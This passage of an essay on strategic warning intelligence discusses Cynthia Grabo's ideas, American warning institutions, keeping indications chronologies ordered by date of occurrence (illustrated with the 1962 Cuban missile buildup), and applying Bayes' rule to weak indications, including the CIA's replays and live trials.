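Schmitt goes further and questions whether long-range analysis can deliver what its supporters expect. The United States had a staff for long-range estimates from 1950, but its intelligence agencies still failed to foresee many major events. In September 1962, a special estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would not send strategic missiles to Cuba. Between 1995 and the September 11 attacks, the agencies' only new estimate on terrorism was a perfunctory update in 1997. Schmitt doubts that another would have made much difference,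 since its drafters would probably have buried any new points under existing views. He thinks officials have always wanted the latest information and always will, and that analysts should help them by judging how reliable it is and putting it in context, without trying to report it faster than television news.

This is a good argument against relying on long forecasts. It is less effective against Grabo's proposal, because analysts can study a long record without writing a long document. They can put the result of six months' rereading into one paragraph, whereas a 60-page estimate can be written without rereading any old reports.

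Daily work also brings access to leaders. The WMD Commission criticized the Brief but still wanted the new director of national intelligence, who would oversee all the agencies, to be responsible for daily support to the president. It argued that without that role, the director would find it very hard to impose standards and priorities on agencies that could cite the immediate needs of important clients.

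Long papers are more likely to go unread. Brookings reported that National Intelligence Estimates were frequently too late, too long and too detailed for senior officials, and that the effort to reach agreement often weakened them. Christopher Kojm, who chaired the council that produces the estimates, recalled in *Change and Continuity* (2015) that he had tried to make them shorter, more readable and therefore more useful to senior readers. A warning analyst who stopped writing for the daily publications altogether might have plenty of time but few readers. It would be better to let the analyst write for the Brief when there is something to warn about, without requiring a contribution every day.

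### Should warning have its own staff?

Grabo thought the best reason for a separate staff was that its members could spend all their time on in-depth research. Patton had justified the American system similarly in its early years, writing that normal current and estimative work could not adequately serve the need for early warning. Grabo also believed that the most accurate judgments in crises had often come from a minority within each agency, and that adding more people to the discussion tended to dilute the judgment until everyone could accept it.

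The CIA's official doctrine was that every analyst is a warning analyst. The analyst who follows Varnia every day knows the country, the sources and the officials who deal with it, and is the most likely to recognize something strange, but gets no extra hours for warning work under the doctrine. In a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Jack Davis (2003) said the doctrine was probably true "if intent rather than effect is the standard."

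Davis thought that the CIA had kept a rough balance between tactical and strategic warning through the 1980s, if all research and estimates are counted as strategic. The government cut the number of analysts in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and the cuts seemed to fall much more heavily on strategic warning and other in-depth work. After September 11, intelligence leaders moved still more analysts to tactical warning. Davis called that understandable but wanted strategic work expanded substantially and quickly.

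Even so, Davis would have left most of this work in the regular units, close to colleagues, databases and policymakers. He proposed more analysts, better training and better career incentives. He wanted analysts to choose topics by how much damage a threat could do, even if it seemed unlikely. Officials would help choose the topics and would also follow the indicators, because they would have to decide whether to spend money on defenses. A smaller specialized group would write independent warnings and give regular analysts a temporary place to work, away from the pressures of their own unit and from colleagues whose conclusions they might contradict.

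The weak point, which Davis himself raised, is that managers or career incentives might let current work drive out the rest again. He said intelligence leaders had to "get the word out" against this. Johnston's interviews suggest this would not be enough. An analyst who hears a speech about long-range work but sees a colleague promoted for daily items will probably write daily items.

As a compromise, the WMD Commission proposed a long-term research unit under the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates. The unit would "wall off" its members from daily demands. At least half would come from other agencies, typically for two years, and then return to their old offices. The commission expected critics to say the unit would divide long-term researchers from people doing current work. It replied that rotating analysts would bring recent experience to the unit and take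 deeper knowledge back.

The commission was more skeptical about giving one office sole responsibility for dissent, because such an office could lose credibility, become an unattractive place to work and develop biases of its own. A warning staff that exists to raise alarms faces some of the same dangers. Those dangers are smaller if its members are free to report that they have found nothing, as Grabo expected them to do most of the time.

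A separate staff can also acquire deadlines. The old Watch Committee printed its report every Friday, and Davis describes a senior policymaker who was indignant at what looked like a bureaucratic need to issue warnings to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. Gilmour points out that warning can also turn into current work when a warning desk finds a serious threat, because its analysts may keep following it day by day until they are doing the same job as the regular desk. To prevent this, they have to hand the threat over and go back to looking for the next one.

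The available evidence suggests that protected time matters more than which unit the analyst works in. A separate warning staff will achieve little if an editor can still borrow its analysts whenever the bulletin is short. A regular unit could do the work if its managers reserved hours for it and gave credit for reviews that find no threat. But a manager under daily pressure can easily cancel those hours, while a separate staff is harder to reassign. This is a good practical argument for Grabo's preference for a separate staff, although nobody has tested it by running both arrangements side by side.

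### The American record after 1975

The United States has tried several arrangements for warning work since the Strategic Warning Staff replaced the Watch Committee. In 1979, after Congress criticized the agencies' warning work, the government created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning. This senior official oversaw warning across the agencies and could challenge the regular analysts' conclusions.

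The post showed its value in July 1990. Most analysts still doubted that Iraq would invade Kuwait when Charles Allen, who then held the post, issued a formal "warning of war" on July 25 and put the chance of an attack at better than even. Iraq invaded on August 2. Few senior officials had acted on the warning, so the post had helped Allen reach a different judgment without getting others to accept it. It is also unclear from one case how much credit belongs to the post rather than to Allen.

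Demand for strategic warning fell after the Soviet collapse. Gilmour argues that intelligence services then turned to threats they already knew about, such as terrorism and the spread of weapons, and that their skill in detecting new threats from faint signs deteriorated. In 2011 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning. The other national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or subject, took over warning in their own fields. This change applied the doctrine that every analyst is a warning analyst to the system's most senior analysts.

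Gentry and Gordon criticized this course in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019). They argued that warning needs dedicated people with deep expertise, because regular analysts have too much current work and officials rarely ask for anything else. Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues also called for rebuilding strategic warning, the subject of the first chapter after the introduction in their RAND Corporation paper, *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (2018).

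Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, argued that an agency must carry out four warning functions: looking for new threats, tracking known ones, supporting decisions during a crisis and delivering explicit warnings. He also wanted a warning mindset that pays attention to what is possible, whereas analysts usually focus on what is most likely. An agency could encourage this mindset in every analyst and still assign particular people to each function, so that it doesn't rely on a general responsibility to get the work done.

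In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut her office by more than 40 percent. Her plan abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that prepared *Global Trends*, a public report published every four years that looked about two decades ahead. Gabbard's office said a draft of the next edition had violated professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. The plan also moved the National Intelligence University, which had published Proctor's work, into the Defense Department's National Defense University.

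The end of the Strategic Futures Group was a loss to long-range analysis, but it is not a clear example of crowding out, because the official reason was political bias, not daily deadlines. *Global Trends* also covered broad changes in population, technology and power, and did not involve keeping files of indications about a particular adversary. Abolishing the specialist post in 2011 probably mattered more for warning in Grabo's sense, and the 2025 plan did not restore the post. The armed forces kept their own warning network, but the United States entered 2026 without a national intelligence officer whose main job was warning.

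## How an analyst keeps a cumulative record

An analyst with a few protected hours a week could spend them on the *indications chronology* that Grabo recommended, a running list of possible indications in the order the events happened. She thought it was the most useful method of warning analysis, but that few offices kept one because it took so much work.

### From a report to an entry

The analyst starts from the raw report and copies out the relevant passage, or summarizes it if it is long. With each extract, the analyst records the source, any evaluation of that source and the date of the event. Grabo was willing to ignore most situation reports and current summaries because they often repeat what arrived two days earlier. She preferred that analysts keep a raw report if they were unsure whether it mattered.

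The analyst then adds a short entry to the chronology. One for Varnia might read: "Day 20. Fuel drums in the forest near the river. One traveler, unconfirmed. On day 22 another traveler saw only timber." When the forester confirms the drums on day 33, the analyst corrects the note on reliability but leaves the entry at day 20. The chronology includes rumors and alleged plans alongside confirmed facts, with the doubts marked. Each entry must have some possible link to hostile action, but the analyst doesn't have to prove that it is connected to any other entry. The chronology can therefore include anomalies, unusual events that nobody has yet explained and that may not fit any existing folder.

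The analyst also records important actions by friendly governments. Suppose Tolsk moved two brigades to the river on day 35. Varnia's decision to hold its exercise closer to the river, reported on day 37, might then be a response. Without the entry for day 35, the decision would look unprovoked.

The analyst rereads the whole list from time to time, since a late report can change the meaning of an early one. When the crisis ends, the office keeps the chronology, extracts from the original reports and any study of what went wrong. Grabo wrote that good warning files improve with age. For ten years hardly anyone asked for the studies of how the Soviet Union had reacted to the Hungarian revolt of 1956, but demand returned in the summer of 1968. She also wanted permanent files on how each country goes to war, including its mobilization laws, alert procedures and major exercises.

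### Why the date of occurrence matters

Varnia's road work and its plasma order happened in the same week, but a file arranged by date of receipt puts them almost seven weeks apart. Suppose two more late reports arrive. On day 63 a student says that the army's bridge-building school canceled a course on day 5, and on day 66 a diplomat mentions that Varnia's leaders held an unannounced meeting on day 1. Health officials, road engineers and a military school don't normally act together, so the analyst has reason to suspect that the leaders decided something on day 1. They may have decided to attack, but a government that expected a flood would also want plasma, sound roads and bridge-builders.

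Grabo reasoned that unusual actions by a national government follow from decisions, and that a major decision usually leads to actions in several fields. If analysts can trace those actions back to a common date, they may learn when the government made the decision and something about its purpose. She disliked the stock phrase that a troop movement increased an enemy's ability to attack "if he should decide to do so," because it implied that the enemy had moved the troops without a plan. But she recognized that leaders often decide in stages and may prepare for an attack they hope to avoid. A shared start date is therefore better evidence of a decision to prepare than of a final decision to attack.

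Analysts can take a long time to accept that an event has happened. Two North Vietnamese regiments reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, but American analysts who specialized in enemy units took ten months to accept that they were there. A file arranged by date of acceptance would have put the start of that buildup almost a year late.

### What indicator lists can do

Grabo advised analysts to organize the file using only the general headings of an indicator list, such as mobilization, and to change them freely. Every crisis produces events that nobody put on the list, and a file divided into the list's specific items would have no place for them.

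She thought the lists were most useful while analysts were writing them. To turn "mobilization" into a dozen specific steps, an analyst who follows daily events has to consult colleagues who know the country's railways, reserves and supply system. Together they draw on general history, the country's military doctrine and its behavior in recent crises. A crisis that ended in war is especially useful because the preparations were certainly real. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, analysts refined several items on their lists for the Soviet Union and its allies.

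The lists are also supposed to guide intelligence collectors, but according to Grabo, a collector abroad might never receive the list or might leave it in a safe. Someone watching a particular city needs to know which barracks or rail yard to check, so Grabo thought short local lists might help more than a long general one.

Once a crisis begins, a count of the items observed can mislead. Grabo wrote that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will." She warned that even a large mobilization would involve only a small part of a comprehensive list, and that the best collection would detect a still smaller part. Suppose the list for Varnia has 200 items, an attack on Tolsk would require 60 of them, and observers could detect 15 of those 60. An official who sees 15 ticks out of 200 may be reassured, although the observers have detected everything they could.

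Dividing a list into early and late steps does not solve the problem. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilized and moved to the border by May 8. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition the next day, normally a last-minute step, and then had to give it back. For such reasons, most lists no longer separated early steps from late ones by the time Grabo wrote.

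### Cuba in order of report

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began secretly sending Cuba ballistic missiles that could reach the United States. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, Lehman (1962) reconstructed for the agency's director what American intelligence had learned and when. For several reports, he gave both the date of the event and the date the news reached Washington. The eight items below are in the order in which officials or analysts in Washington could read them.

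| Available in Washington | Report |
|---|---|
| August 4 | Eleven Soviet ships are sailing to Havana, probably with arms |
| August 31 | Photographs confirm anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba |
| September 11 | A Soviet statement on Cuba puts off a confrontation over Berlin until after the American elections |
| September 20 | An agent passes on a claim that Cuba has mobile ramps for intermediate-range rockets |
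| September 21 | A refugee describes a convoy in Havana carrying long, canvas-covered objects |
| September 27 | Cuba bars Western reporters from leaving Havana without special permission |
| September 27 | Another refugee describes a convoy heading toward San Cristóbal, in the west |
| October 10 | Navy photographs show crates for light bombers on a Soviet ship |

Read this way, the evidence seems to move from defensive weapons in August to a scatter of rumors in late September.

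### Cuba in order of occurrence

The next table rearranges the same items by the date of the event and adds a note on reliability. It also includes two American actions and an early fragment that never appeared in the daily publications. The starting date for the anti-aircraft sites is approximate and comes from a timetable in CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, a collection of declassified documents.

| Date of event | Event | Reliability | Available |
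|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Someone sends a personal message to a Russian in Cuba who was previously at a Soviet missile test range | Intercepted message, a lone fragment | Unpublished |
| Late July | The first ships of the buildup reach Cuba | Voyages firm, cargo inferred | August 4 |
| About August 1–5 | Work starts on anti-aircraft sites in the west | Sites confirmed by photographs, start date estimated | August 31 |
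| September 4 | *US action:* President Kennedy publicly confirms the sites | Certain | Same day |
| September 9 | Someone claims that Cuba has ramps for intermediate-range rockets | Secondhand, very general | September 20 |
| September 10 | *US action:* a White House meeting leads to new flights that avoid the known sites | Certain | Withheld from most analysts |
| September 11 | The Soviet statement puts off a Berlin confrontation | Official text, motive uncertain | Same day |
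| September 12 | The convoy with long objects passes through Havana | Refugee, accurate detail | September 21 |
| September 17 | A convoy heads toward San Cristóbal | Refugee, fits the earlier sighting | September 27 |
| September 25 | Cuba restricts reporters | Official order | September 27 |
| Late September | A Soviet ship carries the bomber crates | Clear photographs | October 10 |

The claim about rocket ramps, the Soviet statement and the two convoys now fall within nine days. According to Lehman's reconstruction, the first large pieces of equipment for the missile sites near San Cristóbal probably landed on September 7 or 8, with a further shipment on September 15. By the end of September, an analyst with the rearranged list could have asked what had arrived in Cuba in the middle of the month.

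The list would have been less help in finding the original decision. Lehman thought Moscow must have decided by the spring to build up Cuba as a military base, and the only item on the list from then is the message of April 11. The Soviet Union also hid its preparations at home extremely well. Grabo noted that thousands of troops, with tanks and missile equipment, left the country without even a rumor of the movement reaching the West.

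CIA analysts did make the most important connection in the table. When the report about San Cristóbal arrived on September 27, they compared it with the one about Havana and tentatively concluded that the two refugees had seen the same convoy. Between October 1 and 3, they prepared a card requesting photographs of the area, where they suspected a site for medium-range missiles. A U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed it on October 14 and found the missiles. The card belonged to a file of suspicious places in Cuba that an interagency group had started on August 20, so a modest cumulative record helped find the missiles.

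Analysts also found details they had missed when they re-examined film from the U-2 flight of August 29. It showed a few vehicles and some construction material at Guanajay, where the Soviet Union was preparing a site for longer-range missiles. Grabo thought that once an item was in the chronology, an office could throw away much of the paper behind it. The Guanajay film is a reason to be careful about discarding records, because a one-line summary cannot include details that nobody has yet noticed.

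### What the separate files missed

The Latin America analysts were following the ships, construction sites and convoys. The separate Soviet and Berlin group was more likely to study the September 11 statement and that month's announcement that Soviet forces were raising their combat readiness. Grabo thought the announcement was probably timed to coincide with the first missiles' arrival, but this became apparent only afterward.

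Another odd report came on September 21, when the president's daily summary said that Moscow was canvassing its armed forces for volunteers to serve in Cuba. Its writers had never seen anything like it, and suggested that Moscow might be replacing men it had sent in a hurry, sending many more, or expecting combat. In a Berlin file, the Soviet promise to wait until after the elections looked like a pause in a long dispute, but an analyst who read it alongside the reports of convoys and volunteers might have asked what Moscow wanted to finish before November. Lehman later thought that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had used Berlin as a diplomatic smokescreen, but admitted that officials in September had not had the benefit of hindsight.

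The analysts' records also left out American actions. Few of those working on Cuba knew that the September flights would avoid the western sites, so most did not realize the photographs they wanted would not come soon. They also could not have noticed a coincidence that Lehman recorded. Recognizable missile equipment apparently moved to the medium-range sites only after Washington had publicly acknowledged the anti-aircraft sites, and at least two weeks after the last U-2 flight over the area. The Soviet Union may have been waiting for the flights to stop, or it may have been following its construction schedule.

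The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected that the Soviet Union was sending ballistic missiles even without the evidence from the convoys. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his cables, he reasoned that such costly air defenses made sense only if they were meant to hide and protect ballistic missiles. He raised the possibility as early as August 10, according to a memorandum in the CIA collection that he wrote after the crisis. In their formal estimate of September 19, the agencies explained the same defenses as protection for Fidel Castro's government. Even an accurate chronology of the sites could not have settled why the Soviet Union was building them.

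### The danger of joining unrelated events

Critics objected that a chronology makes events look connected just because they happened at about the same time. Grabo accepted this criticism of analysts who included everything available to support an ominous theory. But she replied that, after a crisis, people nearly always conclude that more of the information was relevant than they had thought at the time. She also argued that a large and risky military operation affects many parts of a country's life, so analysts should expect signs of it in unlikely places.

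Hindsight makes this reply weaker than it sounds. Suppose a chronology has 200 entries, and analysts recognize 8 as relevant before an attack. Afterward, investigators find that 20 were relevant. Grabo's statement is true, but the other 180 entries were irrelevant, and the investigators knew the outcome when they picked out the 20.

Some of the best evidence for caution comes from Cuba. The CIA's files contained 211 intelligence reports of missiles or related activity there from before January 1, 1962. Lehman wrote that every one was false or a misreading of something else. A chronology of them could have looked like the record of a growing missile base. CIA analysts had good reason to distrust the refugees' reports in September 1962. The accurate detail in two of those reports, rather than the number of rumors, justified a closer look.

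Grabo wrote that investigators looking back on a surprise emphasize fragments that pointed to the event, sometimes without weighing them against the rest of the evidence. She also wrote that analysts may never learn whether some reports were relevant. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, officials who had doubted the earlier signs began to worry about Romania, although there was almost no evidence of a Soviet buildup on its border.

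Her reply therefore justifies keeping an odd report, but not assuming that it belongs with the others. To connect two entries, an analyst needs a link beyond their dating from the same week, such as the same military unit, the same cargo or an order that both events would have required. Offices could also keep chronologies of periods that ended quietly and ask reviewers who do not know the outcome to look for signs of a coming attack. If the reviewers found as many apparent connections in these chronologies as in those from before attacks, such connections would be poor evidence of danger.

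### The work involved

The CIA issued more than 800 reports on events inside Cuba in September 1962 alone. An analyst who spent five minutes dating, summarizing and entering each one would need about 67 hours, not counting rereading. The analyst would have to discard many reports quickly and might discard the wrong ones.

Keeping a chronology up to date saves some time later. Grabo suggested giving each day its own page in a busy period, so that a late report would mean retyping only one page. The analyst can also turn an up-to-date chronology into a written warning quickly, without having to find all the old reports again. If nobody has kept one, someone usually has to compile it after the crisis. The staff of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board compiled the *Chronology of Specific Events Relating to the Military Buildup in Cuba* in this way, using excerpts from the agencies'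 reports. CIA's *Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964) reviewed the timing of the buildup more than a year after the missiles had been found. Grabo admired some studies of this kind but complained that they nearly always came too late to help anyone make a decision.

Grabo already expected analysts to store raw reports on computers. A database can record both the date of an event and the date of its report, and sort entries by either, so nobody has to retype a page. An analyst still has to work out when a refugee saw a convoy and whether another refugee was describing the same one.

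## How weak indications add up, and when they do not

After putting a chronology in order, the analyst has to decide how far its entries should change anyone's opinion. Ten doubtful reports about Varnia may be strong evidence of an attack or almost none. Their weight depends on how often such reports would turn up if no attack were coming, and on whether they are really ten separate reports. Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, worked out a rule for this kind of calculation, and the CIA tried it on warning problems between 1967 and 1976.

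### Bayes' rule with ten reports

The rule is simplest with odds. A 5 percent chance of attack means 5 chances in favor and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. These are the prior odds, the ones that hold before new evidence arrives. The analyst multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence, which is how much more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The result is the posterior odds. With several items of evidence, the analyst multiplies by each ratio in turn:

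posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

This works only if the items are independent, meaning that, whichever hypothesis is true, the appearance of one item does not change how likely the others are.

Suppose Varnia's army cancels harvest leave in 30 percent of the years when it is preparing an attack and in 20 percent of other years. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 19 before the army cancelled leave, they are now 1.5 to 19, a chance of about 7 percent, which is too low to justify alerting a minister. But if nine more independent reports arrive, each with the same ratio, the analyst multiplies the original odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in all. The odds are then 58 to 19, roughly 3 to 1 in favor of an attack.

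| Independent reports | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 10 | 75% |

No report in this series raises the chance by more than about ten percentage points, so a bulletin writer who judges each one as it arrives could reasonably leave out all ten. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An analyst who began at 1 percent would reach only 37 percent with the same reports.

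One strong item can have the same effect as many weak ones. A sign 58 times as likely before an attack as at other times would count as much as all ten of these reports together. Grabo disliked the casual remark that "all indicators are ambiguous." She wanted analysts to ask how rare a sign was, how often it had occurred in crises that ended without war, and how likely it was for any reason except preparation for war. Answering those questions amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio. The ratio would be very high for full national mobilization or for releasing nuclear weapons to commanders' authority. Most signs that reach an analyst are weaker, such as canceled leave.

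### Innocent explanations

Nearly every report has an innocent explanation, and when the report arrives, that explanation is usually right. After the first report about Varnia, the chance that no attack is coming is still 93 percent. But it is a mistake to treat the matter as closed. An analyst who decides that the plasma is for public health resets the odds of an attack to 1 to 19 before considering the canceled leave, then does the same with the flatcars and the fuel drums. After ten reports, this analyst still puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent, having discarded a little evidence each time.

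Grabo wrote that when there were too many facts to dismiss altogether, the favored way to undermine a warning was to offer another explanation for each sign, however implausible, and so destroy the case "thread by thread."

A single explanation that covers all ten reports is much better. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick, who had taken part in the CIA's research as an analyst, imagined a large country that threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. Under the hypothesis "no invasion", the large country may be applying every pressure short of invasion, or it may be doing nothing extreme. Earlier threats and military alerts have almost ruled out the second possibility by the time the troops move. But a government that wants to frighten its neighbor is about as likely to move troops as one that intends to invade, so the troop movement has a likelihood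 ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the odds.

Some invented figures show how this limits what the evidence can establish. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5 percent chance that Varnia will attack, a 15 percent chance that it will only bluff, and an 80 percent chance that it will do neither. Each new sign has a 90 percent chance of appearing in the first two cases and a 5 percent chance in the third. One sign raises the chance of attack to about 20 percent, and a second raises it to nearly 25 percent. Ten more would leave it at about 25 percent, because the signs are as likely before a bluff as before an attack, and the analyst began by thinking a bluff three times as likely.

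To tell whether a government is bluffing, the analyst needs evidence of something a bluffing government would probably not do. A government might move tanks publicly as a threat, but quietly sending blood plasma to field hospitals makes a poor threat because the other side has to notice a threat for it to work. Grabo similarly thought that calling up half a million reservists was unlikely to be a bluff, since it takes workers and money from the rest of the economy and governments have cheaper ways to bluff. She allowed that such measures might still be defensive.

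### Waiting for proof

Some analysts also lose weak evidence by refusing to count a report until they have confirmed it. Order-of-battle analysts, who keep the list of another country's military units, normally want to locate and identify each unit, preferably by its number, before they "accept" it. Grabo thought this was reasonable most of the time. In peacetime a mistake in the list seldom hurts anyone, and analysts would rather make a change late than retract it.

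The standard works badly when an army is on the move, as in the ten-month delay over the two North Vietnamese regiments. When analysts accepted those two, they also accepted several other regiments and the general idea that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments south. After that they rarely took more than two months to accept a new arrival. Grabo concluded that the earlier evidence had been unfamiliar rather than too weak. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds had risen, so the same sort of report was now enough.

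The analysts had treated North Vietnam's own broadcasts much the same way. In 1965 and 1966 Hanoi said publicly that it needed thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of men at "the front." Many analysts dismissed this as propaganda. A few years later they routinely accepted less evidence of the same kind as proof that call-ups were increasing.

Analysts who wait for proof of each unit can also underestimate the total. Suppose they have ten independent reports, each of a different new regiment and each with a 40 percent chance of being true. If they require 90 percent confidence before adding a regiment to the list, they will add none. Yet the best estimate of the number of new regiments is four, and the chance that there is at least one is over 99 percent. An official who sees the unchanged list will probably not realize how likely an increase is.

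During the Hungarian revolt of 1956, the Romanian authorities stopped Western officials from traveling to rail centers north of Bucharest, while several sources reported Soviet troop trains heading northwest through the country. Indications analysts thought this was enough to conclude that troops from the Odessa military district were probably going to Hungary. Order-of-battle analysts refused to accept that conclusion. About six months later, someone identified a division from Odessa in Hungary by its unit number, and the order-of-battle analysts added it to their list at once.

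An analyst can use a doubtful report without treating it as certain. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* gives each item a reliability rating between 0 and 1 and uses the rating as an exponent on the item's likelihood ratio. A report with a ratio of 1.5 and a rating of 0.5 therefore counts as 1.5 to the power of 0.5, or about 1.22. If all ten reports about Varnia have that rating, together they count as much as five fully reliable ones and raise the chance of attack from 5 to 29 percent. Ten fully reliable reports would raise it to 75 percent, while an analyst who waited for proof of every report would leave it at 5 percent.

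Analysts should rate a source's reliability without regard to how plausible its report seems. Zlotnick warned that analysts who think an event impossible will tend to mark down anyone who reports it. Their opinion of the hypothesis then determines how they weigh the evidence, so adding up the evidence leads them back to the conclusion they started with.

### Ten reports from two sources

The figure of 75 percent assumes that the ten reports are independent. Suppose instead that five of them come from one railway clerk and five from one diplomat, and that the later reports only repeat what each man first said. The analyst then has only two items of evidence. Multiplying the prior odds by 1.5 twice gives a chance of about 11 percent.

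Repetition of this kind is easy to miss. The same rumor may arrive through an embassy, a newspaper and a friendly intelligence service, with different wording and a different date each time. A daily report can add to the confusion by repeating the claim whenever a small new detail appears.

The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that this had happened in the president's daily briefings before the Iraq war. In the report's opening letter, the commissioners wrote that the briefings had overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs, through "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data." They found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence on purpose. A reader who received the same questionable claim several times could easily have thought the case was getting stronger, although a repeated claim has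 a likelihood ratio of 1 once the reader has counted it. The briefings suggest that accumulating indications is not always safer than reading the latest news, since here the accumulation took place within the daily briefings themselves.

To avoid double counting, Zlotnick counted events rather than reports as items of evidence. Several reports of one convoy count once, though their number may justify a higher reliability rating. A series of photographs of the same missile site, each showing more construction, counts as one item about whether the site is ready. A week of broadcasts on one propaganda theme also counts as a single item.

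An analyst can have much less evidence than the size of the file suggests. Zlotnick found that the huge amount of information American agencies had collected on Cuba in 1962 covered comparatively few subjects. When only a few items of evidence adjust the starting odds, the answer depends heavily on those odds, which may be little more than a guess.

Refugees' reports of missiles in Cuba were especially hard to weigh. If the analysts left them all out, a hundred reports would count no more than one. If they rated each for reliability, they would be judging in advance whether there were missiles. Zlotnick suggested asking how much more likely such unconfirmed stories were to circulate if the Soviet Union was about to send missiles than if it was not. He admitted the solution was inelegant. Since every such story from before 1962 had been wrong, the ratio could not have been very high.

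### Signs that do not appear

An analyst who multiplies only by the likelihood ratios of signs that have appeared will overestimate the chance of attack. Suppose Varnia would move its field hospitals forward 90 percent of the time before an attack and 10 percent of the time in other years. Observers would have an 80 percent chance of noticing a move, and they have not seen one. The chance of their seeing no move is 28 percent if an attack is coming and 92 percent if not, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.3. This lowers the 75 percent chance of attack estimated from the ten reports to 48 percent.

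Now suppose that observers would notice a hospital move only 10 percent of the time. Seeing nothing is then almost as likely before an attack as in any other year, and the chance of attack falls only from 75 to 74 percent. Grabo insisted that analysts separate true negative indications, which are expected steps that the adversary has not taken, from a lack of information. A cable that reads "troop movements, negative" may mean that someone checked every rail yard and saw no troops moving, or that nobody checked. She also advised analysts not to write "we have no evidence that" when they had little hope of getting such evidence.

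Even good analysts can overestimate their chances of detecting an adversary's preparations, and so treat a lack of reports as much stronger evidence than it is. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin. According to Grabo, Western intelligence collection was then better in East Berlin than anywhere else in the Communist world, and the agencies were confident that any such plan would leak. The East Germans and Soviets prepared almost in front of Western patrols and still achieved nearly total surprise.

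### Why people revise too little

Ward Edwards and other psychologists at the University of Michigan compared people's judgments with the results of Bayes' rule. Zlotnick described one type of experiment, which used two boxes of poker chips. One box held 60 red chips for every 40 blue, and the other held the reverse. Students drew chips from one of the boxes, put each chip back, and gave odds on which box they had.

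A red chip is 1.5 times as likely to come from the mostly red box, so it carries the same weight as one of the reports about Varnia. Each blue chip cancels one red chip. After drawing 12 red and 8 blue, the student has four more red chips than blue and should give odds of about 5 to 1 on the mostly red box. After 56 red and 44 blue, the difference is twelve and the odds should be about 130 to 1. The students grew more confident as they drew more chips, but their confidence rose much less than it should have.

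Other students read a scenario about an international crisis in which the six hypotheses were five possible wars and peace. For each new event, they judged how many times more likely it would be under each war hypothesis than under peace. When these ratios together implied odds of 19 to 1 for a war (95 percent), the students typically gave odds of about 2 to 1 (67 percent). When the ratios implied 19 to 1 for peace, they gave about 6 to 1.

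These experiments support Grabo's complaint that people who accept each indication may still reject the conclusion, but they do not prove that analysts should always be bolder. The experimenter makes the draws from a box independent, whereas events in a crisis usually provide overlapping evidence. Some of the students may have sensed that the later events in the scenario added little to what they already knew, in which case part of their caution was sensible.

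### The CIA's replays of Cuba and Korea

In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence designed a test of the rule using past crises. For Cuba, it compared two hypotheses: that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to the island, and that it would not. The analysts assumed odds of 10 to 1 against missiles as of January 1962, then gave each later item a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating.

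One item combined several signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union, including Raúl Castro's departure from Moscow in July without a final communiqué. The analysts thought missiles were slightly less likely to be placed with a quarrelsome ally, and gave this item a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8. Another item covered hints from Cubans of some new strength by September. One Cuban reportedly called NATO a belt of bases around the Soviet Union and promised that Cuba would be its buckle. The analysts gave this item a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a reliability of 0.5. Together the two items move the odds only from 10 to 1 against missiles to about 9.4 to 1 against.

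By mid-September the evidence had brought the odds to about 3 to 1 against missiles, which agreed with that month's official estimate. Grabo, citing a study of this kind, put them at more than 3 to 1. By the end of the first week of October they were even. The odds against missiles had taken more than eight months to fall to a third of their starting value, then fell to a third again in about three weeks. Odds of 3 to 1 against might have reassured an official in September, but learning how fast they were changing would have given that official a reason to order more photographs.

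The final odds depended on the starting odds. If the analysts had started at 30 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left them at 3 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick therefore thought an analyst might be able to safely report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds since the starting date. He also recommended repeating the calculation with different ratios and ratings to see whether the conclusion changed.

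The CIA also applied the rule to the Korean War in a 1968 report. Grabo wrote that one such replay gave odds of 3 to 1 in favor of major Chinese intervention by mid-November 1950, shortly before China's main offensive. She believed that the warning analysts who had done the most research would have given higher odds at the time, perhaps 5 to 1, but nobody had asked them for a number.

People who knew how these crises had ended chose the ratios in the replays. Zlotnick wanted them to base the ratios on what analysts had thought at the time, as recorded in old estimates and studies. Grabo doubted that anyone could recover the uncertainty and pressure of a live crisis, or would include all the irrelevant reports that analysts had on their desks.

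### Live trials, 1969 to 1976

A trial on current events avoids hindsight. The CIA ran one in September 1969, when some intelligence officers thought the Soviet Union might attack China within a month. Six senior analysts from six offices took part, according to Charles Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. On August 30, their estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

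Each week the analysts gave a new estimate by their usual methods. They also listed the events that had influenced them, and the organizers merged the lists into one without duplicates. An event could also be something that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists. The analysts then judged how likely each event was if an attack was coming and how likely it was if not, and the organizers used Bayes' rule to calculate a second estimate from these judgments.

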